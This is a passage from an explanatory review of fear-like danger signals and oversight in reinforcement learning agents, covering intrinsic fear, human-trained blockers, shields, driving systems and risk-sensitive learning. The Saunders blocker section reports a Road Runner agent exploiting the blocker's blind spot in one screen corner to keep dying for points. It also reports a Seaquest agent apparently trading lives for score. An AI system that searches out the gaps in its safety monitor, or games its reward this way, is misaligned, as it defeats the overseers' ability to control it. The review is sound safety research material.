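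Ω ← (1 − η)Ω + η|δ|, ω = min(κΩ, 1).

In the main simulation, η is 0.06 (α times another parameter, set to 0.6) and κ is 6.5. An agent that doesn't know its surroundings makes large errors, so fear has more influence early on and less as the agent learns. Ω resembles the cleaning robot's Insight signal, except that Ω changes what the agent does.

Like Insight, Ω does not depend on whether a surprise was good or bad. If Ω starts at zero, a single painful square worth −0.1 raises ω to about 0.04, while reaching the goal for the first time, worth +1, raises it to 0.39. Reaching the goal therefore increases the weight on fear about ten times as much as the painful square does. The agent also begins with no fear, because Ω and every Vₚ start at zero, and it can become afraid only after being hurt.

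### Results in a small grid

The agent starts in the top-right corner of a grid, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal in the bottom-left corner. Some squares on the way are painful, and one move in ten slips sideways. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, repeated this 10 times, and compared the agents' total pain and total steps.

A fixed weight of 0.5 was safer than 0.1 or 0.9, but it was slow. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both safety and speed. It lost track of the goal, and because the episode continued until it reached the goal, the extra wandering brought extra pain. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling further because the accidental slips kept surprising the agent.

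Some of the trouble at ω = 0.9 may have little to do with fear. The formula multiplies every learned value by 1 − ω, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, T. For moves other than withdrawal, ω = 0.9 is equivalent to a tenfold rise in T, which in the first section's example cut the choice of the better move from 99 per cent to 62 per cent. In this model, then, strong fear makes an agent more likely to withdraw and more random in its other moves.

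The comparison also favours the flexible agent in some ways. Its final weight of 0.42 is not far from 0.5, and the study included no agent fixed at 0.3 or 0.4. Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values of κ and η in each environment but tested only three widely spaced weights for the fixed agents. They acknowledge this and claim only that some values of κ and η ease the dilemma, though they also found that nearby values worked.

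A bigger concern is that the fearful agents learned their withdrawal moves beforehand, in the same grid, with the rewards removed and random starting points. They therefore began with knowledge of how to get away from pain that the ordinary learner had to discover, and the pain totals cover only the 1,000 episodes that followed. A reviewer of Mahajan and colleagues' paper pointed out that an agent would have to meet a great deal of danger to learn these moves. Mahajan and colleagues replied that animals already have them through evolution. An engineer could perhaps train the agent in a simulator instead, provided that it contained the right dangers.

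### How constant fear starves an agent of experience

Two further simulations show why a high fixed weight does harm. One is a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, where crossing a painful patch carries a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right side is only slightly better, and an agent without fear ends up on each side about equally often. As Mahajan and colleagues raised ω, the agent went left more often.

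The value of a reward spreads back along a corridor to the junction only if the agent repeatedly walks down it. A fearful agent rarely goes right, so its values there stay low, which gives it less reason to go. Mahajan and colleagues call this *sampling asymmetry*. The agent lost little in their maze because the two sides were nearly equal, but the same process could keep an agent from learning about a reward that was well worth the pain.

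In the other simulation, three routes led to the goal, and the longest was painless. Pain fell as ω rose to 0.7, but above that, both pain and the number of steps increased. The most fearful agent kept to the painless squares while it searched for the goal, but it searched for so long that accidental slips caused it more pain than a short painful route would have. The best fixed value of ω was different in each environment tested, so a designer would need to know the environment in advance to choose it.

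Constant fear can also trap an agent in the very harm that it fears. In a grid meant to resemble chronic pain, Mahajan and colleagues gave the agent the option of staying still in a painful place. With constant fear it often stayed there and failed to reach the goal, whereas the flexible agent got out. They compare this with an experiment in which a quarter of rats failed to learn to avoid a shock because they froze. A fear system is only as good as the withdrawal response it triggers. (Avoidance that keeps itself going also matters for prediction, and a later section covers it.)

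The flexible agent also adapted better when the goal moved to another corner after 500 episodes. It found the new goal efficiently, while the agent fixed at 0.5 kept its old behavior.

### Would heavier penalties do the same job?

The editors of eLife, which published *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, judged the paper's main conclusion convincing. One of the three reviewers was much more doubtful and asked whether an ordinary learner would do just as well if every punishment counted for more. It probably would in the T-maze, where doubling the penalties raises the patch's penalty to at least 1. That cancels the reward behind the patch, so the agent goes left without any fear system.

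Mahajan and colleagues did not run this comparison. They concede that heavier penalties might produce similar behaviour, and say they aren't arguing that the fear system is necessary. Their remaining case for it is mostly that researchers know which brain circuits carry Pavlovian fear but haven't found a clear counterpart for a general sensitivity to punishment. That is a good reason to use the model to describe people, but not a reason for an engineer to prefer two systems to one with a larger penalty. The flexible weight may be a better reason, since an ordinary penalty stays the same size however well the agent knows its surroundings, but nobody has yet shown that this difference matters.

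The same reviewer objected that the agent isn't strictly safe, because it will walk to its death if the promised reward is large enough. The inequality above supports this objection. At ω = 0.42, advancing scores higher whenever its advantage is more than about 0.72 times the expected punishment. The fear system gives harm more weight, but it sets no limit on how much harm the agent will accept. The reviewer suggested using a fixed threshold beyond which the agent would not consider a path at all.

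Most of these simulations also include no catastrophic outcome. The penalty for a painful square is a tenth of the goal's reward, and the agent carries on. One extra simulation has a moving predator that kills the agent and ends the episode. Mahajan and colleagues found a flexible setting that balanced safety and speed there too. However, they told a reviewer that this simulation might not represent real predators accurately, because the agent has no model of how the predator moves.

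### A test with jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people use flexible fear by showing 28 healthy adults a series of coloured jellyfish in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, the participant touched the jellyfish or drew back, and then might get a painful electric shock. For one colour, touching avoided the shock 80 per cent of the time, and for another, drawing back did. For two other colours, participants got a shock half the time in the first 120 trials, whatever they did. After that, they could control the shocks by touching one of these colours and drawing back from the other.

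If fear rises with uncertainty, people should draw back too often while outcomes are uncontrollable, and less often later. They should also be quick to draw back and slow to touch. Participants learned the task, receiving 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 for guessing and about 66 for perfect play. But none of the direct tests of fear reached statistical significance. The closest was the tendency to draw back too often (p = 0.0504). The predicted decline in that tendency, the flexible model's distinctive claim, was far from significant (p = 0.76).

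Mahajan and colleagues blame noisy measures, which don't separate fearful withdrawals from random ones, and instead rely on comparing four models of the participants' behaviour. The scores below estimate how well each model predicts data it was not fitted to, and lower scores are better. The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the scores and the 6,720 choices.

| Model | Score for choices | Typical probability of the actual choice | Score for choices and reaction times |
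|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,202 | 54.3% | 12,539 |
| With a fixed leaning to one action | 7,960 | 55.3% | 12,303 |
| With the leaning and constant fear | 7,948 | 55.4% | 12,296 |
| With the leaning and flexible fear | 7,864 | 55.7% | 12,206 |

Flexible fear scores best both times, and its improvement over constant fear is larger than constant fear's improvement over no fear. But the gain per choice is small, and the largest improvement comes from the fixed leaning, which for most people was towards *touching* the jellyfish.

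The order of the trials is another problem, because uncertainty only ever went down during the experiment. Any tendency that faded with practice might therefore have looked like fear falling with uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half. They recorded skin conductance and brain activity as well, but the participants' movements made the recordings too noisy to use. The sceptical reviewer thought the task too artificial to reveal much about real life, since drawing back from a real jellyfish doesn't get anyone stung. The experiment is suggestive evidence at best that people become less fearful when the world becomes predictable.

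### From small grids to larger agents

A small grid is useful for studying how a mechanism works because researchers can inspect every value. The explanation of how constant fear deprives an agent of experience should also apply to larger agents, since it depends only on the agent learning from what it visits, but the specific numbers should not. An agent in a grid stores a separate fear for each square, but an agent that meets millions of different situations has to generalise from one to another. Generalising could protect it from a danger it has never met, or make it afraid of harmless things that look similar. Grid experiments can't show which would happen, though researchers have tested fear penalties in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network does the generalising.

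Another obstacle is that surprise depends on the size of the rewards and punishments. In the main simulation, ω = 0.42 corresponds to an average error of about 0.065. If every reward and punishment were ten times as large and the errors grew in proportion, κΩ would be about 4.2, so ω would reach its maximum of 1 and the agent would ignore its learned values completely. Mahajan and colleagues had to retune κ for each small grid, and a designer can't do that for an agent that moves between environments nobody has listed.

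Surprise is also an imperfect guide to when fear is needed. Mahajan and colleagues note that Ω doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, so an agent in a noisy but harmless world would stay cautious permanently. Too little fear is probably worse for safety. In a deterministic world, errors shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and ω shrinks with them, even if the danger hasn't changed. The agent then chooses by Q alone, and a large gain can outweigh an injury. Mahajan and colleagues showed the punishment memory withstanding a larger reward in the T-maze, where every weight was fixed. They have not shown that one agent can have both the lasting memory and the flexible weight's speed.

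The fading also leaves the agent exposed to rare, large losses like deck B's, because Ω halves in about 11 uneventful steps after a scare.

### Fear learned from others

An agent that can learn fear only by being hurt is poorly protected against anything that could destroy it. People avoid this problem by learning from others. In *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans*, Lindström, Golkar and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of learning about danger, in three experiments with 120 participants. Participants learned that one of two pictures was dangerous by getting shocks, by watching a film of someone else getting them, or by being told. They then chose repeatedly between the pictures and tried to avoid shocks. For half of them, the "dangerous" picture was now the safer choice.

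Karolinska Institutet's *Social threat learning influences our decisions* (2019) reports that films and instructions influenced these choices as strongly as real shocks did. People kept avoiding the picture they had learned to fear even though this brought them more shocks. Lindström and colleagues call the transfer "surprisingly inflexible".

The effect is also hard to undo. In *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making*, Selbing and colleagues repeated the test with 230 people who had learned the threat by observation. When the threat no longer held, the odds of making the better choice were a third of what they were when it did. A typical participant halfway through the test would choose correctly about 74 per cent of the time instead of 90. Some participants had first gone through extinction training, in which the feared picture appears repeatedly without a shock, but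 Selbing and colleagues found no sign that this weakened the effect.

A model much like the grid agent describes such behaviour fairly well. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Pavlovian Observational Learning on Decision Making*, Kang, Golkar and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 people doing a similar task. A model using a weighted mix of observed threat and instrumental values fitted their choices better than instrumental learning alone. The effect of the observed threat shrank after the experimenters swapped the dangerous and safe pictures halfway through.

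Other experiments suggest that people have more control over Pavlovian influences than this. In *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control over fight or flight decisions* (Eder and Mitschke, 2025), participants learned which monsters to expect in which surroundings, and the surroundings then affected whether they chose to attack or retreat. When new instructions reversed the pairings, the influence on their choices reversed too. In *Social threat avoidance depends on action-outcome predictability* (Sequestro, Serfaty and colleagues, 2024), people avoided angry-looking avatars more when they could predict the results of their actions, but still avoided them more often than chance when they could not. Avoidance in people is therefore partly automatic and partly dependent on what they believe and want.

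An engineer could give an artificial agent inherited fear in much the same way, by training it on records of other agents' accidents. Unlike the grid agent, it would be wary before its first injury. But it would also inherit any mistakes in those records, and if it avoided whatever it had learned to fear, it would rarely get the experience that could correct them.

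## Can a learned danger signal keep an agent from disaster?

The people in those experiments held on to a fear after it had stopped being useful. A deep reinforcement learner is prone to the opposite fault. It learns that something is disastrous, avoids it for a while, then forgets and does it again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) described this problem and proposed adding a second network that learns to predict danger. The work, first posted in 2016, is still the clearest attempt to build fear into a deep learner for safety.

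### Why a deep learner forgets

The cleaning robot keeps its values in a table, so updating one cell leaves the others unchanged. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q for each action, which lets it handle far more states. The estimates share the same weights, so adjusting the weights for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

The agent trains this network on a store of its past experience. Once the agent stops crashing, crashes become a tiny share of the store or drop out altogether, and training no longer keeps the network's value estimates for fatal moves low. A bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the crash. Lipton and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember that it shouldn't.

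In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether forgetting was the cause. They made a strip at the bottom of the screen in the video game Pong off limits and set the penalty for entering it higher than anything the agent could win in a game, but the agent never stopped entering it. They then took an agent that had mastered the game and varied whether it kept learning and whether it always made its top-rated move or sometimes chose others at random. A separate program blocked the forbidden moves, so the figures are for attempts per game.

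| How the agent chose moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated move | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice explains some of the agent's attempts at forbidden moves, but the attempts stopped completely only when the agent also stopped learning. While it was learning, the probability it gave to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Switching off learning is therefore the simplest way to prevent forgetting, but it only suits an agent that has nothing left to learn and an environment that doesn't change.

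### How intrinsic fear works

Lipton and colleagues wanted an agent that could keep learning safely. Their method, *intrinsic fear*, needs someone or something to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

1. The agent plays as usual and records the states it passes through.
2. When a catastrophe occurs, the last few states before it go into a *danger buffer*. The number of steps that count as "before" is the *fear radius*. Earlier states in the episode go into a *safe buffer*.
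3. A second network, the *fear model* F, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. For any state s it gives a number F(s) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that catastrophe is near.
4. The agent subtracts this number, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the target it uses to update its learned values:

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′).

If λ is 0.5 and the next state has a fear of 0.4, the target falls by 0.2. A move that ends in catastrophe has the target r − λ. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero because they found that this made training more stable.

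The danger buffer prevents forgetting. Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent can store them all, and half of the fear model's training examples always come from this buffer, however long ago the last crash was.

The even split also makes F overstate the danger. Suppose that 1 per cent of the states an agent encounters come shortly before a catastrophe. A network trained well on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states will assign a fear of 0.5 to a state whose true risk is 1 per cent, and 0.9 to one whose true risk is about 8 per cent. In signal detection theory terms, the fear model has a low criterion.

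Fear here is a penalty applied during learning. The fear model, F, depends only on the agent's current state, so fear does not linger as a mood would. The agent chooses actions using only its learned values. A designer could therefore delete the fear model after training without changing the agent's behavior, although the agent might start forgetting again if it kept learning.

### What fear can cost

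A penalty for approaching danger could make an agent give up too much reward. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on that loss. Let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, with later steps counting less if γ is below 1. Let π* be the best policy without fear and π̃ the best policy once the penalty applies. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then

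η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

The penalty is never more than λ, and π* incurs it on at most a fraction ε of steps, so it lowers the score of π* by at most λε. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, its penalised score is at least as high as that of π*. Removing the penalty can only raise the score of π̃, so its unpenalised score is at most λε below that of π*.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 per step. If the best ordinary policy averages a reward of 0.60 per step, the best policy with the fear signal averages at least 0.59.

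This is reassuring only where good policies keep well away from danger. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave, where going slightly closer than the best shave is disastrous. A razor in use is always a few movements from a cut, so even a perfect barber would spend most of its time in the danger zone. At ε = 0.9 the permitted loss is 0.45, and the best fearful policy might be not to shave the customer at all. A larger λ also weakens the guarantee. In one of their experiments λ was 40, so once ε reaches 0.025 the permitted loss is as large as the largest possible reward, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

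The theorem also assumes a fear model that raises no alarms outside the danger zone and an agent that finds the best policy. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the extra loss shrinks as the number of labelled states grows. However, its proof includes a factor of 3,200, so the guarantee is useful only with an enormous sample. Both theorems show that fear need not reduce the agent's performance much, but neither limits the number of catastrophes, so only experiments can show whether fear prevents them.

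### The early experiments

Lipton and colleagues ran their tests with the small networks of the time. In a game they invented, *Adventure Seeker*, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it steps off the top. An ordinary DQN soon learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it began always walking uphill, and died. With a fear radius of 5, every fearful agent stopped dying within 14 runs of the game.

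The second test was *Cart-Pole*, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short fear radius, the agent survived for millions of steps in some runs but had many catastrophes in others. In the bad runs, the fear model signaled danger exactly five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to recover. In the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, a graded warning that left time to recover. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20, and the fearful agent then did far better than the ordinary one. The short-radius results also suggest that fearful agents can be unpredictable, since two copies of the same program could turn out safe or unsafe depending on how the training went.

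They also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored more and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed, while the fearful one learned quickly because it could learn from collisions long before its first successful crossing. In Seaquest, the fearful agent scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it had learned to trade lives for points. By the definition in the first section, fear made that agent better at the game but not more cautious.

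The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, making an ordinary DQN replay its catastrophes more often, but the DQN did no better than before. This suggests that the warning zone matters as well as the memory of catastrophes.

### Learning fear from examples

An agent with intrinsic fear has to die before it can learn what to fear. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* by showing the agent examples of danger first.

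Their agent has to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. If it steps into the road, the episode ends with no penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no sign that anything went wrong. Before training, the researchers recorded 38 three-move sequences towards the road and 38 in other directions. A memory network learned to tell them apart. As the agent explored, this network compared the agent's last few views with the recorded ones and estimated the probability of a dangerous approach. Whenever that probability passed a threshold, called the criterion, the agent received a negative reward.

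The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, each lasting at most 150 steps. The ordinary learner uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method, and all the fearful agents add a fear signal to it.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
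| Fear, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Fear, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 | 0.082 |
| Fear learned from single images | 60.8 | 0.000 | 0.028 |

At the two lower thresholds, the agent lasted 12 and 18 per cent longer than the ordinary learner. At 0.25, it was punished for anything faintly like the recorded danger, and in one run it moved to a place with no penalty and avoided every view that resembled the road. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people fear irrelevant features of a threat. At 0.95, only near-copies of the recorded danger triggered fear, and the agent explored more, reached the goal more often and had shorter episodes than the agent without fear.

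These agents averaged a reward of 0.001, which is hardly a solution to the task, although the paper presents them as able to solve it. An earlier method that began with a known optimal policy averaged 0.769. Because the ordinary learner earned nothing either, there was no reward for fear to reduce, and the experiment can't show whether fear made the agent cautious or merely avoidant. It does show that a few dozen examples can change how long an agent survives.

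The last row may be the most useful for a designer. When the memory network learned from single images instead of sequences, it always produced some fear, which added a penalty of about half a point per step. The agent was penalized for every step it stayed alive but not for dying, so the best policy was to walk into the road. A fear signal that never switches off can lead an agent to seek the catastrophe the signal was meant to prevent.

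### Borrowing a driver's pulse

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) took their danger signal from people's bodies. When a person is frightened, blood moves away from the skin and the pulse in a fingertip weakens. A sensor recorded this pulse while four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car through a maze. A network then learned to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view of the road. Because the pulse could weaken well before a collision, or without one, the signal gave the learning agent far more feedback than crashes alone.

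The agent's reward was a weighted mixture,

r̂ = wr + (1 − w)r̃,

where r is the reward for the task, r̃ is the predicted pulse strength and w sets the balance. At w = 1 the agent was an ordinary DQN. Averaged over ten runs on each of three driving tasks, agents with a mixed reward learned faster and went longer without a collision during training. At low values of w the car hardly moved, which kept it safe and useless. A weight of about 0.25 gave the best balance.

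McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the weight on fear over training, with w = 1 − 1/N in episode N. Fear was the whole reward in the first episode and 2 per cent of it by the fiftieth. This agent was quicker to learn to avoid crashes than any agent with a fixed weight, which is consistent with Mahajan and colleagues' argument for making fear strong early and weak later.

To test whether the pulse only measured how close the car was to a wall, McDuff and Kapoor replaced it with a reward based on the exact distance to the nearest wall. The agent trained with that reward did worse. They think the drivers' pulses also reflected such things as turning too fast in a tight space. The distance reward is a fair control but a weak alternative, since engineers would normally take speed into account too. The experiment also doesn't support the somatic marker hypothesis, because it used the pulse to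 label dangerous views and didn't show that the drivers needed their pulse to steer.

HealthDay's *Passengers brain signals may help self driving cars make safer choices* describes a later system from Tsinghua University that measures passengers' brain activity during the ride and switches to more conservative driving when they seem stressed. The system depends on passengers to notice the danger.

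### A penalty or a veto?

A large enough reward can outweigh any of these signals, because they are all penalties. This is perhaps what happened in Seaquest. Saunders and colleagues built the kind of fixed limit that the sceptical reviewer of Mahajan and colleagues' paper wanted.

For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and replaced every catastrophic move with a safe one before it took effect. A network called the *blocker* learned to imitate these decisions, then permanently took over from the person. Since a missed catastrophe was much worse than a needless block, the researchers set the threshold for blocking low. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt. For comparison, other agents received the penalty but could still make the move.

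Agents with only a penalty kept causing catastrophes in all three games. Agents with the blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and they scored better. The Pong blocker even worked on an agent that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek the forbidden strip. A penalty works only by changing what an agent learns to value, but a blocker can veto an action whatever the agent has learned, even if it has forgotten the danger.

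In Road Runner, which was harder, the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level, so Saunders and colleagues counted any death on that level as a catastrophe. An early version of the blocker worked for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that the blocker didn't stop it from dying if it waited in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike anything in the blocker's training examples. The agent had in effect searched for the blocker's mistakes, because finding one raised its score. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. There was still about one death in every 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 with no oversight.

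A blocker also has to detect danger while there is still time to act. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a single well-timed move could prevent. In Cart-Pole, a blocker that first intervened five moves before the pole fell would be too late to prevent the fall.

Another way to veto moves is to predict where each one leads and forbid those that end somewhere unsafe. Engineers call this a *shield*. It fails when the world changes and the predictions go wrong, and Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), in *Fear Field*, added a kind of fear for exactly that case. Their robot crosses a grid of 100 squares, 16 of which are holes. Partway through, the floor becomes slippery and each move carries the robot one square too far. The shield then forbids every square within a distance δ of a hole, where

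δ = |actual position − predicted position|.

The wider margin stays in place until the shield has predicted 800 steps in a row correctly. This is the lasting shift of criterion proposed in the first section as fear's most useful effect. The flexible fear in Mahajan and colleagues' model also rises with surprise, but here surprise means the safety system itself can't be trusted, which is a much better reason for caution.

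Over 50 trials, an ordinary learner reached an unsafe state 0.77 per cent of the time, a shielded one 0.0156 per cent and one with the fear field 0.0018 per cent. The shield alone prevented most of the failures, and the fear field removed almost nine-tenths of the rest. In 60 per cent of trials, the robot with the fear field never fell into a hole. But δ grows only after a prediction has failed, so it cannot prevent the first slip. The robot also took longer to find a new route. In two trials it never recovered when the floor returned to normal, because it kept falling in before it could collect the good data the shield needed to correct its predictions.

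### Fear in simulated traffic

Researchers have taken the idea furthest in driving. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2024) reports that a driving agent developed there had fewer collisions and traffic violations in ambiguous situations than other autonomous driving programs. The agent also avoided collisions better than human drivers did when a vehicle suddenly cut in.

In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared that agent, FNI-RL, with their own and a dozen others at simulated junctions without traffic lights. They object that FNI-RL's fear depends only on the current state, so it doesn't show which action would make things worse. Their system predicts several steps ahead and computes fear from the chance of a collision and the uncertainty of the prediction. When fear is mild, a long-term policy chooses the action, with expected fear counted as a penalty.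 When fear is strong, a short-term policy takes over, and the system replaces any action outside a "fear boundary" with the nearest one inside it.

Part of the boundary is a minimum amount of braking. For another vehicle at distance d, closing at speed v, the required acceleration is

b = −v² / 2(d − d_min).

If the car is closing at 10 metres per second from 25 metres away and must keep 5 metres clear, it has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 15 metres, it has to brake twice as hard. Both figures come from the textbook formula for stopping in time, which an engineer could use without describing it as fear.

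Rong and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision, calculated from their success rates.

| Version | Simpler junction | Busier junction |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Long-term policy only | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| … without the fear cost | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Short-term policy only | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| … without the braking rule | 6.9% | 8.0% |
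| … without any boundary | 13.3% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of fear reduced collisions, and removing the "fear boundary" increased them most. The boundary combines a braking rule that responds to danger with a fixed limit on steering and acceleration that is the same in all traffic. Removing the braking rule raised the collision rate by 2.2 and 1.3 percentage points, and removing the fixed limit as well raised it by another 6.4 and 10 points. Most of the boundary's benefit therefore came from the fixed limit, which does not depend on fear.

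At the hardest junction, the full system collided in 2.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 6.5 per cent for FNI-RL and 10.4 per cent for CADRE, a driving agent whose reward is designed to discourage risky actions. The best rival, SafeAuto, which uses a language model and encoded traffic rules, collided in 3.3 per cent. Over the 450 test episodes, that is 15 collisions against the full system's 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Rong and colleagues also ran their own reproductions of the rival programs, which may not have been tuned as well as the originals.

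Rong and colleagues' car finished fastest, but its median time to collision was 1.10 seconds, compared with 1.57 for the rival with the widest margin. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit another vehicle if neither changed course. Rong and colleagues call the driving "somewhat aggressive". The car may be better at telling dangerous gaps from safe ones, which would count as caution by the first section's definition.

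No reported comparison settles whether fear contributes anything. Such a comparison would keep the two policies and the predictions but replace the fear cost with an ordinary collision cost, tuned just as carefully. The next section covers the obvious candidate for that replacement, constrained learning, which directly limits an agent's expected cost.

### Who labels the danger?

A learned danger signal can only be as good as its labels, and in all these systems the labels come from outside the agent. In the Atari games, they came from the loss of a life or from a person at the controls. Sanchez and colleagues chose their examples by hand, Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues gave the shield a complete map of the holes, and the traffic simulator reported each collision. Only the labels based on drivers' pulses didn't require anyone to decide what was dangerous, but pulse reflects arousal, which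 also rises for other reasons.

Labelling is expensive because catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden strip, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the person started with an agent that careful, the same job would have taken 110 days. The safer the agent already is, the longer it takes to build a safeguard for the dangers that are left.

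Dangers that nobody labelled can enter the training data as examples of safety. In Lipton and colleagues' method, any state that doesn't come shortly before a recognised catastrophe can go into the safe buffer. If a household robot scalds someone and no one has listed scalding as a catastrophe, the moments before it are stored as safe, and the fear model learns to give them a low score. The blocker has the same weakness, since it treats every move that the person let through as acceptable.

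An agent that keeps updating its fear model can correct such a mistake, but only after the harm has happened and someone has recognised it. Saunders and colleagues' blocker needed no accidents to start learning, but it stopped learning when the person left. They suggest calling the person back whenever the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. Novelty would then be a reason for caution, and the system for detecting it would have to catch every new danger.

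## Does risk-sensitive learning give the same caution without fear?

Every danger signal in the previous section depended on labels from outside the agent, but an agent can also learn caution from the rewards it already gets. An ordinary learner estimates only the average return from each action, so many good results can outweigh a rare disaster. If the agent instead learns how likely each possible return is, it can choose the action whose bad outcomes are least bad. Engineers call this *risk-sensitive learning*, and it works without a fear signal.

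### Choosing by the worst outcomes

In *distributional* reinforcement learning, the agent replaces the single value Q(s,a) with a set of numbers that describe the spread of returns. One common method, QR-DQN, uses quantiles. The 10 per cent quantile is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. To learn it, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of a small step whenever a return is higher, and lowers it by nine-tenths of the same step whenever a return is lower. These changes balance when one return in ten falls below the estimate.

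The agent then needs a rule for comparing one spread with another. The usual choice is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which is popular in finance. CVaR at level α is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome, so a lower level means more caution. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a general formula that also works when there are only a few possible outcomes:

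CVaR_α(Z) = max over ν of { ν − E[max(ν − Z, 0)] / α }.

Here Z is the return, E is the average, and the best ν is the value at the edge of the worst fraction.

Suppose a safe option always pays 1, and a risky one pays 3 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. The risky option has the higher average, 1.85. Its worst half consists of the whole 5 per cent chance of −20 and another 45 per cent in which it pays 3, so

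CVaR₀.₅ = (0.05 × −20 + 0.45 × 3) / 0.5 = 0.7.

The formula gives the same answer with ν = 3. For any level α of at least 0.05, the CVaR of the risky option is 3 − 1.15/α.

| Level α | CVaR of the risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | Risky |
| 0.575 | 1 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Safe |
| 0.1 | −8.5 | Safe |
| 0.05 | −20 | Safe |

This rule handles the Iowa Gambling Task's deck B better than most healthy players. At α = 0.1, one card is worth $0 from deck C, −$200 from D, −$250 from A and −$1,150 from B. But the agent can rank deck B last only if it has learned about the large loss. An agent that tries the earlier risky option 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of never getting −20, and it would then choose that option at every α.

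CVaR also doesn't solve the problem that led Mahajan and colleagues to build a fear system, which is that a later reward can cancel out an injury. If a route always does the same damage on the way to the same reward, its return never varies. Its CVaR then equals its average at any level, so using CVaR doesn't make the agent any warier of that route.

### Are the learned tails real?

Choosing actions by their worst outcomes only helps if the agent has learned those outcomes correctly. To check whether agents do, Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained 33 agents on simplified versions of three Atari games, using QR-DQN and two other distributional methods. For each agent, he picked the states where its network predicted the largest differences in risk between its two best actions. He then restarted the game from those states and played each action out 2,000 times.

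Between 40 and 95 per cent of the strongest predictions were wrong, depending on the method and game. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every possible future gave the same return, but the network still predicted that one move was riskier than the other. Among the states where one action really was safer, the results for QR-DQN at a level of 0.1 varied greatly between games.

| Game | CVaR picked the safer action | Ordinary average picked it |
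|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% |

Prasad found no way for an engineer to tell in advance which kind of game they had. Training an agent to maximise CVaR from the start did not help either. However, an agent using CVaR did choose the safer action at least 99 per cent of the time in a test corridor. Each step there offered a sure payment or a coin toss with the same average payoff, and the agent could see how much was at stake in the toss.

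The corridor shows that the method can learn real, visible risks. The Atari agents' two best actions rarely differed much in risk, so the agents mostly had no such risks to learn, and their errors were mainly false alarms. A deep learner may well also miss real risks, by forgetting its worst outcomes as Lipton and colleagues described.

### Risk over a series of choices

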